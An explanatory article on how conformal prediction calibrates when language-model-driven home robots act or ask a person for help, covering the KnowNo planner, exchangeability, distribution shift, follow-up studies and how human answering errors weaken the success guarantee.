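# Conformal prediction guarantees for home robots in unfamiliar houses

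## Prediction sets, calibration and exchangeability

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for turning a model's confidence figures into sets of answers that contain the right answer at a rate the user chooses in advance, such as 85% or 95%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces it to work by Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators in the late 1990s. The method treats the model as a black box, so an engineer can attach an error rate to a neural network's answers without understanding how the network produces them. Robot builders use the sets to decide when a robot should act, when it should ask a person, and how wide a margin it should leave around obstacles. The guarantee of the chosen rate depends on a condition called exchangeability, which roughly means that the situation in front of the robot could just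 as well have been one of those used to calibrate it. This condition is hard to meet for home robots, because engineers don't calibrate them in the houses where customers use them.

A language-instructed home robot typically runs three components in a row. An object detector takes a camera image and outputs a list of objects, such as a blue mug, a white mug, a glass and a teapot. A planner, often a large language model (a neural network trained to predict text), uses the list and the user's instruction to select the next step, such as "pick up the blue mug". A motor skill, which is a low-level control program, then turns the step into movements of the arm and gripper. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a planner of this sort with a rule for when the robot should ask a person. An error in one component can cause errors in the next. If the user wants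 the white mug and the detector misses it, the planner can only choose among the other objects, and the robot will grip the wrong one even if the motor skill works correctly.

The detector and the planner both attach a number between 0 and 1 to each candidate answer. The numbers usually come from a softmax, a function that rescales a network's raw outputs so that they are positive and sum to 1. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) treats these numbers as only heuristic, although they look like probabilities. Training pushes them towards the probability of each answer but doesn't guarantee that they match it. A network that has overfitted its training examples may output 0.99 for answers that are wrong one time in five. Ren and colleagues stress that language models are also prone to producing plausible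 but wrong plans with high confidence. Their example is a robot that hears "place the bowl in the microwave" in a kitchen with two bowls, one of them metal. An engineer who writes the rule "act when the confidence exceeds 0.9" cannot tell from it how often the robot will pick the wrong bowl.

### Split conformal prediction with 19 scores

Full conformal prediction, the original form of the method, retrains the model for every candidate answer, which is infeasible for a large language model. KnowNo uses split conformal prediction, which trains the model once and then, without changing it, measures how its confidence behaves on fresh examples.

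The engineers need a calibration set of labelled examples not used in training. For a planner, each example is a scenario, consisting of an environment, an instruction and the goal the person has in mind, and someone labels it with the right answer. The engineers also choose a failure level ε, the rate at which they will tolerate missing the right answer.

1. For each calibration example, compute a nonconformity score, a number that is larger the worse the model did. A common choice is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right answer, so a confidence of 0.95 gives a score of 0.05.
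2. Sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. This score is the threshold.
3. For a new input, compute the score that each candidate answer would have if it were the right one.
4. Keep every answer whose score does not exceed the threshold. These answers form the prediction set.

Suppose the calibration set holds 19 scenarios and ε = 0.15. The scores, invented for this example, are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.11, 0.14, 0.17, 0.20, 0.24, 0.29, 0.33, 0.38, 0.46, 0.55, 0.62, 0.78 and 0.91. Then k = ⌈20 × 0.85⌉ = 17, and the 17th smallest score is 0.62. The prediction set therefore includes every answer in which the planner's confidence is at least 1 − 0.62 = 0.38. Three new requests might give the following results.

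| Request | Planner's confidence in each object | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|
| "Bring me the blue mug" | blue mug 0.93, white mug 0.04, teapot 0.02, glass 0.01 | blue mug |
| "Bring me my mug" | blue mug 0.50, white mug 0.41, glass 0.06, teapot 0.03 | blue mug, white mug |
| "Bring me something for the flowers" | glass 0.35, teapot 0.31, blue mug 0.19, white mug 0.15 | empty |

The confidences sum to 1, so at this threshold no set can hold more than two answers. The procedure allows empty sets, which count among the cases in which the set misses the right answer.

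The n + 1 in the formula matters when calibration data are scarce. With 19 calibration scores and a target of 85%, the threshold is the 17th smallest score. This takes in 89% of the calibration scores, more than the target, because the new example counts as a twentieth score. Using the 16th smallest score, which takes in 84% of the calibration scores, would give a coverage of only 80%. With very few examples, k is larger than the number of scores. Five examples at ε = 0.15 give k = 6, and by convention the threshold is then infinite and every answer enters every set. A finite threshold requires at least six examples for ε = 0.15 and 99 for ε = 0.01.

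### Why the coverage is at least 17/20

Coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the right answer. Its value can be derived from ranks alone, as Kuchibhotla (2020) does in *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests*.

The right answer in the new scenario has a score, but the robot cannot tell which of its candidate scores this is because it hasn't been given the right answer. If this score and the 19 calibration scores are all different and exchangeable, all 20! orderings of the 20 scores are equally likely. The new score has any given rank in exactly 19! of those orderings, so each rank from 1 to 20 has probability 19!/20! = 1/20.

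The right answer enters the set when the new score is below the threshold, which is the 17th smallest calibration score. This happens when the new score ranks 17 or lower, because at most 16 calibration scores are then below it. If it ranks 18, 19 or 20, at least 17 calibration scores are below it and the right answer is left out. The set therefore contains the right answer with probability 17/20, or 85%.

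Ties can only raise coverage, so the general guarantee is "at least" the target. They occur in practice, for instance when a planner rounds many confidences to exactly 1. Kuchibhotla breaks them by adding a tiny random number to each score, which makes every rank equally likely again. For n distinct scores, Angelopoulos and colleagues give the exact coverage as ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉/(n + 1). This exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1), or about a quarter of a percentage point with 400 calibration examples.

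The coverage guarantee does not depend on the model's accuracy. A planner that gave each of four objects a confidence of 0.25 on every request would earn a score of 0.75 every time, so the threshold would be 0.75 and each prediction set would contain all four objects. These sets would always include the right object but would be useless for choosing it. Better models yield smaller sets. Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, distinguish validity (the stated coverage holds) from efficiency (the sets are small enough to be informative). The guarantee also doesn't require knowing the distribution of household requests or collecting a large sample, since the 17/20 coverage is exact with 19 examples.

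The guarantee requires the 20 scores to be exchangeable, which is why calibration data is kept out of training. A model tends to do better on examples it was trained on, so their scores would be lower, and a new score would rank near the top more often than if all 20 were exchangeable.

The 85% describes the procedure before anyone has collected data. In Shafer and Vovk's explanation, a person could safely offer odds of 17 to 3, before the first scenario arrives, that the set will contain the right answer. After seeing that the set is empty, or that it lists every object in the kitchen, the person would be foolish to keep offering those odds, because the outcome is already certain. Statisticians call this guarantee marginal coverage. It averages over draws of both the calibration set and the test example, so the coverage inside any one house can differ from 85%.

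### Exchangeability in a household

Random quantities Z₁, …, Zₙ are exchangeable when their joint distribution is the same in any order, so their order carries no information.

Suppose a family logs 200 requests to its robot over a month. An engineer draws 20 of them at random, one after another, then calibrates the planner on the first 19 and tests it on the last. Each of the 20 was equally likely to be drawn last, so exchangeability holds. It holds even if the family's habits changed completely in the third week, because a request from any week is equally likely to land in any position in the draw.

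Suppose instead that the engineer skips the shuffle, calibrates on the first 19 requests of the month and tests on one from the last day. In between, the family has replaced its assorted mugs with six white ones that differ only in a name painted on the base. "Bring me my mug" now has six candidates, each with a confidence of about 0.17. They all score about 0.83, above the threshold of 0.62, so the prediction set is empty. Because later requests now tend to score higher, the test score is not equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks, and the argument for 17/20 coverage no longer applies.

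Textbooks often state the guarantee under a stronger condition, that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). This means that knowing some examples gives no information about the others, and that each example, taken alone, follows the same distribution. Examples that are i.i.d. are always exchangeable, but exchangeable examples can be dependent. The shuffled cards are exchangeable but dependent, because a card that has been dealt cannot turn up again.

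Kuchibhotla gives another case, in which each quantity is the sum Xᵢ + Z of an independent part Xᵢ and a part Z that all of them share. Houses have many such shared parts. Suppose an engineer picks a house at random and records all 20 scenarios there, under a dim kitchen lamp that raises every score by the same amount. The scores are dependent, because a high first score suggests that the kitchen is dim and that the second score will be high too. But they are still exchangeable, so the coverage of 17/20 holds.

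Moving the twentieth scenario to another house, picked at random in the same way, breaks exchangeability. Each score still follows the same distribution, but 19 of them share a lamp and the twentieth does not, so the order matters again. If lighting outweighed everything else, the new score would fall below the threshold only when the new kitchen was brighter, which is about half the time. Identical distribution is necessary for exchangeability but not sufficient, which is easy to overlook when an engineer calibrates in a single test apartment and describes it as typical.

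Dependence among the test examples does less harm. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to driver warnings and robotic grasping. For driving, it calibrates on short snippets from many different scenes, then tests on several snippets from one new scene. The test snippets resemble one another, but each is individually exchangeable with the calibration set, so the guarantee applies to each, though failures may still occur together. Similarly, an engineer could calibrate on one scenario from each of 19 randomly picked houses and then send the robot to a twentieth for ten requests. Each request has a coverage of at least 17/20 when averaged over the houses that might have been picked, but all ten may fail in that house.

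### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution that produced the calibration data and the one the robot encounters in use. New lighting, unfamiliar crockery or a family that phrases its requests unusually can cause it. The robot's own actions can also cause it, for instance when it puts mugs back on a shelf where no calibration scenario had them; this is called closed-loop shift. Under shift, the new score may not be equally likely to take each rank, so the proof no longer applies, although the prediction sets look the same as before. Coverage can fall below its target, or rise above it in an easier house, where scores are lower. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) defines the coverage gap as the target coverage minus the coverage obtained. In its example of Australian electricity use, the coverage of ordinary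 conformal prediction with a 90% target fell far below that level for a long stretch of the data.

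## The KnowNo planner's rule for asking for help

KnowNo uses conformal prediction to calibrate a robot's choice of its next step. Ren and colleagues, at Princeton University and Google DeepMind, believed they were the first to use it for language-based planning. The robot acts when its prediction set contains exactly one step and otherwise asks a person for help. This rule requires a usable confidence for every candidate step and an argument that turns a guarantee about prediction sets into one about finished tasks.

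### Turning a plan into a multiple-choice question

KnowNo makes the language model choose a single letter so that the length of a plan's wording doesn't affect its score. A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. Multiplying these probabilities gives a score for a whole sentence, but every factor is below 1, so a long sentence tends to score lower than a short one that means the same. For example, "Open the top drawer and put the sponge in it" and a wordier version of the same plan would get different scores.

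1. The program gives the model a list of the objects in the scene, the person's instruction and a few worked examples from other scenes. The model writes four possible next steps that differ in meaning.
2. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the five to reduce bias from their order.
3. A second prompt shows the scene again with the five lettered options and asks for the letter of the correct one. The program reads off the probability of each letter as the next token. These five numbers are the confidences.
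4. Every option whose confidence is at least 1 minus the threshold enters the prediction set.
5. If the set has one member, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows the person the options, or turns them into a question such as "Do you like peanut butter or not?". The person picks the right option if it is there and stops the robot if it isn't. If the right option is "an option not listed here", the person supplies the missing step.

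To calibrate, the engineers run the first three steps on each scenario, label the correct letter and turn its confidence into a nonconformity score as before. Ren and colleagues used 400 scenarios per experiment and raised the threshold slightly above the basic formula's value, so that the target would hold with 99% probability for their one calibration set.

To test whether the letters helped, Ren and colleagues also calibrated on whole-sentence probabilities, with ε = 0.15, in a simulated task with coloured blocks and bowls. The candidate sentences varied most in length when instructions were vague about number ("put some blocks in the green bowl"). On these instructions, the robot using sentence probabilities asked for help in every trial, and its average set held 4.06 options. With letters, it asked in 79% of trials, and the average set held 2.17. For instructions with vague words for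 colours and shapes, the help rate was 32% with sentences and 18% with letters. Correcting the sentence scores for length did not help (36%), so Ren and colleagues suggested that the multiple-choice format gets better confidences from the model as well as removing the length bias.

Sometimes more than one step is acceptable. If someone asks for a soda and there are a Coke and a Sprite on the table, either will do. In such scenarios, KnowNo treats the acceptable option with the highest confidence as the right answer. The calibration stays valid because the same rule picks the label in every scenario, which keeps the scores exchangeable. The robot can then fetch the Coke without asking.

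### Two bowls and a microwave

Ren and colleagues use the example of a kitchen with one plastic bowl and one metal bowl, which shows what the rule does and where it can fail. The probabilities below are invented. The middle and right-hand columns use the same instruction, but in the right-hand column the model happens to give the metal bowl the higher probability.

| Option | "Place the plastic bowl in the microwave" | "Place the bowl in the microwave" | Same instruction, model leans to metal |
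|---|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Put the plastic bowl next to the microwave | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Put the metal bowl next to the microwave | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| An option not listed here | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

With the 19 calibration scores used earlier and ε = 0.15, an option needs a confidence of at least 0.38 to enter the prediction set. For the clear instruction, the set contains only the plastic bowl, so the robot acts. For the ambiguous instruction, it contains both bowls, so the robot asks which one the person means. In the right-hand column, the set contains only the metal bowl. This is a wrong singleton, a set whose only member is wrong, so the robot puts metal in the microwave without asking.

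With a lower ε, the robot would avoid this error. At ε = 0.05 the threshold is the 19th smallest score, 0.91, so an option needs a confidence of only 0.09. Both bowls are then in the right-hand set, so the robot asks for help. But the lower confidence requirement applies to every request. "Bring me something for the flowers", which gave an empty set before, now gives a set of all four objects.

If the set contains only the right option, the robot does the right thing. If it also contains others, the person picks the right one. So the robot can fail only when the right option is missing from the set, and conformal prediction limits that to a rate of ε. If the set is empty or holds several options that are all wrong, the person stops the robot and loses some time. The robot takes a wrong action without warning only when the set holds a single wrong option. The rule doesn't control how the failures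 divide between these cases. It also doesn't weigh them by harm, so a metal bowl in the microwave counts the same as a Pepsi in place of a Coke.

Ren and colleagues also claim that KnowNo asks for little help. They prove that the average set is as small as possible if the model's confidences equal the true probabilities, but smaller sets don't always mean fewer questions. Two sets of two options cause two questions, while a set of one and a set of three have the same average size but cause only one. Ren and colleagues leave a method that directly maximises the number of single-member sets to future work.

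### Plans of several steps

Sorting three objects into two bins takes several decisions, and the model receives a new description of the scene before each one. The descriptions within a scenario depend on each other and on the robot's earlier actions. An engineer who pools individual steps from many scenarios into one calibration set therefore can't assume that the steps are exchangeable.

KnowNo treats the whole sequence of steps as one example. Write f(xᵗ, yᵗ) for the model's confidence in the right step yᵗ, given the description xᵗ at time t. The score of the scenario comes from the worst step:

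score = 1 − minₜ f(xᵗ, yᵗ)

If the model gives the correct steps confidences of 0.92, 0.55 and 0.81, the scenario's score is 1 minus the lowest, or 0.45. The threshold is the usual quantile of the scenario scores. Scenarios drawn independently from one distribution are exchangeable, even though the steps within them are not.

This gives a prediction set of whole plans, containing every plan whose lowest confidence is at least 1 minus the threshold. The robot can't compute this set in advance because it hasn't seen the later descriptions yet, but it can build a set for each step when the step comes up, using the same threshold. A plan's lowest confidence is at least 0.38 exactly when the confidence of every step is at least 0.38, so a plan belongs to the set of whole plans exactly when each of its steps belongs to the set for that step. The guarantee for the whole plan therefore holds when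 the robot builds the sets one step at a time.

The robot's mistakes change what it sees next (closed-loop shift), but the calibration sequences record only descriptions that follow correct steps. Ren and colleagues handle this in their proof by considering the first step at which the set lacks the right option. Until then the robot, with help where needed, has done everything correctly, so its descriptions are the ones that calibration would have produced. The scenario counts as a failure at that step, whatever happens afterwards. The probability that such a step ever occurs is at most ε.

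A simpler method would divide ε among the steps. With ten steps and ε = 0.15, each step gets 0.015, which requires at least 66 calibration scenarios for a finite threshold. The method is valid, but it makes the prediction sets larger than necessary because it allows for the worst case, in which no two steps fail in the same scenario. KnowNo's score also has a drawback, because a single low-confidence step determines the score for the whole scenario, and long plans have more chances of containing one. When long plans are common in the calibration set, the threshold rises and the robot asks for help more often at every step, including the easy ones.

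*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, presents KnowNo as a statistical rule for seeking help but adds that exchangeability is less plausible in sequential settings. The sequence score resolves this problem for the steps within a scenario, but not for a series of scenarios in one house, where the same family, crockery and lighting recur.

### The premises behind the success rate

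The promise that the robot completes at least a share 1 − ε of its tasks rests on four premises:

1. The new scenario comes from the distribution that produced the calibration scenarios.
2. The text given to the language model names the objects in the scene correctly.
3. The person answers correctly, which means choosing the right option whenever the set contains it.
4. The robot succeeds in carrying out the chosen step.

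The distribution premise is enough for conformal prediction to guarantee coverage of the labelled answers. The guarantee extends to finishing the task only if the other premises also hold, and KnowNo's calibration doesn't measure how often they do. Ren and colleagues list all three premises as limitations and hope to include perception and motor control in the calibration later.

The kitchen trials tested the premise about execution. Counting the person's help, the planner chose a correct plan in 87% of trials, so the conformal part met its 85% target, but the robot completed the task in only 76%. Ren and colleagues put the success rate of the motor skills at around 86%, and 0.87 × 0.86 is about 0.75, so the skills account for nearly all of the gap. If planning and motor errors are independent, the planner would have to be right in about 99% of scenarios (0.85/0.86) for the whole robot to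 reach 85%. The engineer would have to set ε near 0.01, and the robot would ask many more questions to compensate for motor errors, even though asking doesn't make the motor skills more reliable.

If the robot drops an egg at the first step of a multi-step plan, the next description of the scene includes an egg on the floor. No calibration sequence contains that, because those sequences follow only correct steps. The proof for multi-step plans therefore needs reliable motor skills for its statistical guarantee as well as for completing the task.

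The premise about objects held partly because Ren and colleagues set up their experiments to satisfy it. In one experiment with toy food, the object detector often failed to tell dark items apart, such as peanut butter and a meat patty, so they changed the scenarios to keep such toys out of the same scene. For some of the harder kitchen tasks, including putting the plastic bowl in the microwave, they assumed the object locations were known and scripted the robot's movements. These choices are reasonable for testing a planner, but the measured success rates therefore leave out most of the errors a detector would make in a cluttered kitchen.

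### The trials of 2023

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with several rules that lack a guarantee. The main one, Simple Set, uses the same letter probabilities as KnowNo and adds options to the set in order of confidence until their sum exceeds 1 − ε. This would be correct if the confidences were true probabilities. They tuned Simple Set's ε in simulation until its plan success matched KnowNo's, then compared how often each asked for help. Another rule, No Help, always carries out the option with the highest confidence.

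| Task and rule | 1 − ε | Plan success | Task success | Trials with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toys: KnowNo | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Sorting toys: Simple Set | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Sorting toys: No Help | – | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Kitchen: KnowNo | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Kitchen: Simple Set | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Kitchen: No Help | – | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0 |

In the sorting task, a robot arm sorted three toy foods onto two plates according to whether a simulated person liked them. There were 28 toys, and the prompt gave the person's opinion on ten of them. The robot had to guess or ask about most of the others, which explains why it asked at least once in 92% of trials, and at 58% of steps, with KnowNo. Simple Set asked at 72% of steps, or 87% when given the same ε of 0.25 as KnowNo. Motor skills mattered little, as the arm failed only once in KnowNo's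 50 trials. It was helped by clear tape that the researchers had stuck on the donut, the waffle and some other toys to give the suction gripper a smooth surface.

Fifty trials are too few to show that a plan success of 0.76 precisely matches the target of 0.75. With 38 successes in 50 trials, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.63 to 0.86. The evidence that the rule reaches its target comes mostly from the proof and from the simulated tasks, where Ren and colleagues ran 200 trials for each kind of ambiguity and KnowNo deviated least from the target overall.

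In the kitchen task, a mobile robot stood at an office counter with drawers and waste bins. Each scene had three objects from a list of 18: drinks, bags of chips, fruit, an energy bar, sponges and bowls. The instructions came in seven equally likely types. Some were clear ("Bring me a Coke"), some had several acceptable answers, some did not specify the drawer, and some were unsafe if the robot misread them. GPT-4 wrote the more inventive ones, such as a request for "something with a kick", which could mean an energy drink or jalapeño chips.

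In all the experiments, the researchers wrote templates over fixed lists of objects and drew the calibration scenarios at random from the resulting distribution. For the simulated blocks, the template combined a few verbs, numbers, colours and positions. The test scenarios were drawn from the same lists, so they had the same distribution as the calibration scenarios, as the guarantee requires. This makes the trials a fair check of the algorithm, but they did not test how it performs with objects outside the lists or in a family's own kitchen. For real use, Ren and colleagues imagine a robot that collects its calibration set in the home from the person it serves.

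In one KnowNo kitchen scenario, a Sprite, a Coke and a bag of chips were on the counter, and the robot was told to put the soda in the drawer. KnowNo's set contained only one action, putting the Coke in the top drawer. The person did mean that, so the robot succeeded without asking. Ren and colleagues attribute the result to the language model's bias towards top drawers. In scenarios of this type, the person was equally likely to mean either drawer, so a planner with this bias would choose the wrong one about half the time and never ask. Its success rate averaged over all seven types of instruction could still meet the target.

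The planner in these trials was PaLM-2L, a 2023 Google model. Ren and colleagues also ran the kitchen scenarios, without the robot, on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was strongly biased towards options D and E. Its plan success was still 0.87, but it needed help in 86% of scenarios. Both models are now several generations old, so these help rates are a poor guide to how often a current planner would need help.

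### A replication with mixed results

Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025), in *AmbiK*, reran KnowNo on its original 300 kitchen tasks with GPT-3.5-Turbo. They measured a success rate of 0.79, compared with 0.87 in the original, and a help rate of 0.85 (0.8 in their main text), compared with 0.86. They attribute the lower success rate to the different language model, but their lower target success rate seems at least as likely a cause. They set it at 0.8 in all their conformal experiments, while the original used 0.85. A success rate of 0.79 is about what a target of 0.8 should produce.

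Ivanova and colleagues then tried the rule on AmbiK, their own, harder dataset of 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks, each an ambiguous instruction and a clear version of it. The average scene lists about 23 objects, where KnowNo's had three. They calibrated on 100 tasks and tested on 800. Under the rule, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 never asked for help on any type of task. Their sets also rarely contained what the person wanted. GPT-4's sets included 9% of the keywords from the intended action on clear tasks and 2% on tasks that depended on the person's preferences. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, asked for help in about half of all cases, whether the instruction was ambiguous or clear. Prompting the model to label its own answer "certain" or "uncertain" gave better keyword scores than the rule did in most cases.

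Ivanova and colleagues attribute the missing questions to overconfidence: the GPT models put nearly all their weight on one option, so the set has one member. But calibration should correct for this by giving large sets to a model that is often confidently wrong, so that the robot asks all the time. The reported figures are hard to reconcile with a correctly calibrated rule. The study lists a conformal value of 1.00 for both GPT models, and the pattern of help rates across models only makes sense if this is the minimum confidence an option needs. Proper calibration at a target of 0.8 would give that value only if the model had been almost certain of the right answer in at least 81 of the 100 calibration tasks, which the low keyword scores make unlikely.

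The study's scoring may explain some of this. The keyword score gives no credit for a set that correctly contains "an option not listed here", and an empty set counts as not asking, although KnowNo would call a person. So the AmbiK results are weak evidence against the coverage guarantee. The Llama-3 result is more informative because it concerns usefulness. A robot that asks for help with half of its clear instructions and half of its ambiguous ones isn't directing its questions to where they are needed, even if its coverage is fine.

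### Training the planner to need less help

The rule spread quickly to other kinds of planning. Jun Wang and Yiannis Kantaros worked on two early conformal planners, one from 2023 for tasks written in temporal logic and one from 2024 for teams of robots. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), a paper on translating instructions into formal logic, cites both.

*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025), by the same researchers, addresses how often the planner asks for help. It keeps KnowNo's worst-step score and its rule of acting without help when the prediction set contains a single option, but changes the language model. The planner moves an agent through a small grid world with keys, balls, boxes and doors, choosing among six actions at every step. The researchers started from Gemma3-1B, a small open model that was overconfident and wrong on these tasks. At a target of 95%, its prediction sets always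 contained all six actions, so coverage was 100% but the planner asked for help at every step.

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model with a two-part loss. The first part is the usual penalty for giving the right action a low probability. The second applies only when the right action is already in the prediction set, and it grows with how far the model's confidence in the top-scoring wrong action exceeds the minimum confidence. Training therefore improves accuracy first and then pushes wrong actions out of the set. The minimum confidence changes as the model does, so the program recomputes it at intervals.

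Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the help rate from 100% to 12.7% of steps, and the new loss reduced it to 9.7%. With the new loss, the planner completed about half of its missions without asking any questions, compared with 41% after ordinary fine-tuning. Most of the gain therefore came from training the model on the task, not from the new loss. Coverage was 98.7% with either method, well above the 95% target, so the planner may be able to ask even fewer questions.

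With the threshold from the grid world, coverage stayed at 98.1% in a different grid world with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. That test had only 80 scenarios, a smaller grid (3 × 5 cells, down from a 6 × 6 workspace) and the same four types of mission. The change was much smaller than a move to a different house.

### Models that hide their token probabilities

KnowNo uses the model's probability for each answer letter, which many commercial models don't show to users. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses frequencies instead. It asks the model the same question ten times and takes the share of replies that give each answer as the confidence in that answer. Replies that use different words for the same thing, such as "box" and "package", count as the same answer if their measured similarity in meaning exceeds a set value.

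Their program translates instructions into linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", from which other software can compute a robot's plan. It builds each formula one symbol at a time and, like KnowNo, scores a sequence by its worst step. When the main model, GPT-4o, gives a set of several answers, the program queries a second model, DeepSeek v3, and keeps only the answers that appear in both sets. It asks a person only if several answers remain. To keep the guarantee valid, the score is the lowest frequency of the right answer across all steps and both models, so the right answer is in both sets at least as often as the target rate.

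With a 99% target and 200 calibration scenarios, the program translated 99.24% of instructions correctly and needed a person for 4% of them. Without the second model, it needed a person for 36.5%. With a 95% target, it translated 94.44% correctly and never needed a person. These success rates cover only the translation, so finishing a task still depends on the premises about perception and motor skills. The low help rates also depend on the instructions, which mostly name objects by number, such as "crate 8". If an instruction could refer to either of two bowls, a second model could hardly tell which one the person meant.

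If the right answer never appears among the ten replies, its frequency is 0 and the scenario scores 1. At ε = 0.05, ten such scenarios among the 200 would push the threshold to 1, and every possible reply would belong to every set. Letters avoid this problem because KnowNo's menu always has five entries, the last of which stands for everything else. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) describes a related method for AI agents in general. It ranks the sampled answers by frequency and scores each example by the right answer's rank, or as infinite if that answer never appeared.

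### Other uses for the size of the set

Later work keeps the prediction set but changes what happens when the set is large. In *CommCP* (2026), several agents share a task, and the threshold determines which objects they mention in messages to each other. *CovNav* (2026) uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot searching for an object can rely on a quick answer from the language model and when the model should reason at length. It does not ask a person for help, which suits a search because more reasoning about the layout of a house may well help.

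*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) stays closest to the original rule but applies it nearer to the robot's movements. A motor policy proposes several actions, software describes each in words, and a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) judges which of them fit the task. The threshold comes from the same quantile as KnowNo's, but the score differs when several actions are suitable. KnowNo only requires the set to include the acceptable option with the highest confidence, whereas this method penalises leaving out any suitable action, so its sets are more conservative.

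## What the rule assumes about the person who helps

KnowNo's success guarantee depends on a person who answers every question correctly and stops the robot when no option is right. Ren and colleagues state this assumption in their proof, follow it in their experiments and leave human error to future work. People in real households mishear questions, guess or leave the room, and some are young children. A weaker form of the guarantee still holds under these conditions.

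### A success bound for a fallible helper

Suppose the task takes a single planning step. The robot fails if the right option is missing from the prediction set, which has probability at most ε. It also fails if the set contains the right option among others, so that the robot asks, and the person picks a wrong one. The probability that at least one of two events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

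P(failure) ≤ ε + P(the robot asks and the person errs)

The last term is the help rate multiplied by the person's error rate on the questions the robot asks. In KnowNo's kitchen trials, ε was 0.15 and the help rate was 0.67. If the person gets 5% of the questions wrong, the term is 0.67 × 0.05 = 0.0335. The failure rate is then at most 0.15 + 0.0335 = 0.1835, so the success rate is at least about 0.82 instead of 0.85.

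The inequality holds even if the person and the planner tend to make mistakes in the same scenes. It is slightly pessimistic, because it counts a scenario twice if the right option is missing and the person also errs. The person's error rate has to come from questions the robot asks. These arise mostly in ambiguous scenes, so accuracy on ordinary requests would probably overstate how well the person answers them.

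The help rate of 0.67 comes from one set of trials and could be higher elsewhere. An engineer who doesn't trust it can use 1 instead, which gives a success rate of at least 0.80. With a 5% error rate, lowering ε to 0.10 restores the original guarantee of at least 0.85 however often the robot asks, but it also means larger sets and more questions.

The person has more chances to err when a plan has several steps. In the toy-sorting trials, KnowNo asked for help at 58% of steps. If a trial has three steps, one per toy, that makes about 1.7 questions per trial. A person who answers 5% of questions wrongly then raises the failure bound by at most 0.087, which lowers the guaranteed success rate from the 0.75 target to about 0.66.

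The 5% is an assumption, as are the figures in Pathak and Krishna (2026). *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* simulates a robot arm that has just failed at a task and must either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person for the cause. The scripted person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful reply such as "hard to say from here" 15% of the time, and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. Models whose own diagnoses were no better than always guessing the most common cause reached an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.81 when they asked, about the same as the person's. If an unhelpful reply also leaves the task undone, the error rate in KnowNo's bound is 20%, and the kitchen guarantee falls to about 0.72.

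### Questions built from the robot's own options

KnowNo builds its question from the prediction set, using simple rules to word it in the toy-sorting task and the language model in the kitchen. The person's view of the scene therefore depends on which objects the robot has listed and which actions it treats as possible.

Ren and colleagues kept peanut butter and meat patties out of the same scene because the detector mixed them up, but a household won't keep them apart. The simulated person liked peanut butter and disliked meat patties. If the robot mistook a patty in its gripper for peanut butter and asked whether the person liked peanut butter, the person would truthfully say yes and the patty would go on the wrong plate. Halting the robot would do almost no harm, perhaps leaving one toy unsorted, but the person couldn't tell from the question that anything was wrong and would notice only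 by watching the gripper.

The same thing can happen with other kinds of question. In *ProCompNav*, Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a simulated robot that searches a home for one particular object among several of the same kind, such as one of five cabinets. It asks yes/no questions about features and discards the candidates that don't fit the answer. The researchers examined 134 runs in which the robot had discarded the object the user wanted. One possible cause they checked for was a wrong caption, which listed a feature the candidate lacked or left out one it had. With such a caption, the robot can discard the right object even when the user answers correctly.

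Suppose the person wants the Coke put in the fridge, but the robot asks only whether to put it in the top or the bottom drawer. The person ought to halt the robot, then repeat the instruction or walk to the fridge. Many people would just name a drawer. Naming one doesn't change the success rate, because a set without the right option already counts as a failure within ε, but the robot now takes a wrong action instead of stopping harmlessly. If the set includes "an option not listed here", the person can supply the right step without halting the robot, provided the question makes clear that other answers are welcome.

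If nobody is home to answer its question, the robot has to halt by itself. KnowNo asked for help in 67% of kitchen trials, so without a person it could have finished at most 33% of them. If someone is there to answer only half of the questions, the bound on the failure rate is 0.15 + 0.67 × 0.5, or about 0.49. Halting before the first step leaves a chore undone, while halting halfway through can also leave milk on the counter and the fridge door open.

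When several options are acceptable at different steps, Ren and colleagues list them in order of the model's confidence and ask the person to choose the highest acceptable one. A person in a hurry may always choose the first option, which is the robot's own best guess. In the kitchen trials, acting on the best guess without help produced a correct plan 62% of the time, so a robot with this kind of helper would do no better than one that never asked. Saying "stop" is just as quick, and the only loss is that the task goes undone.

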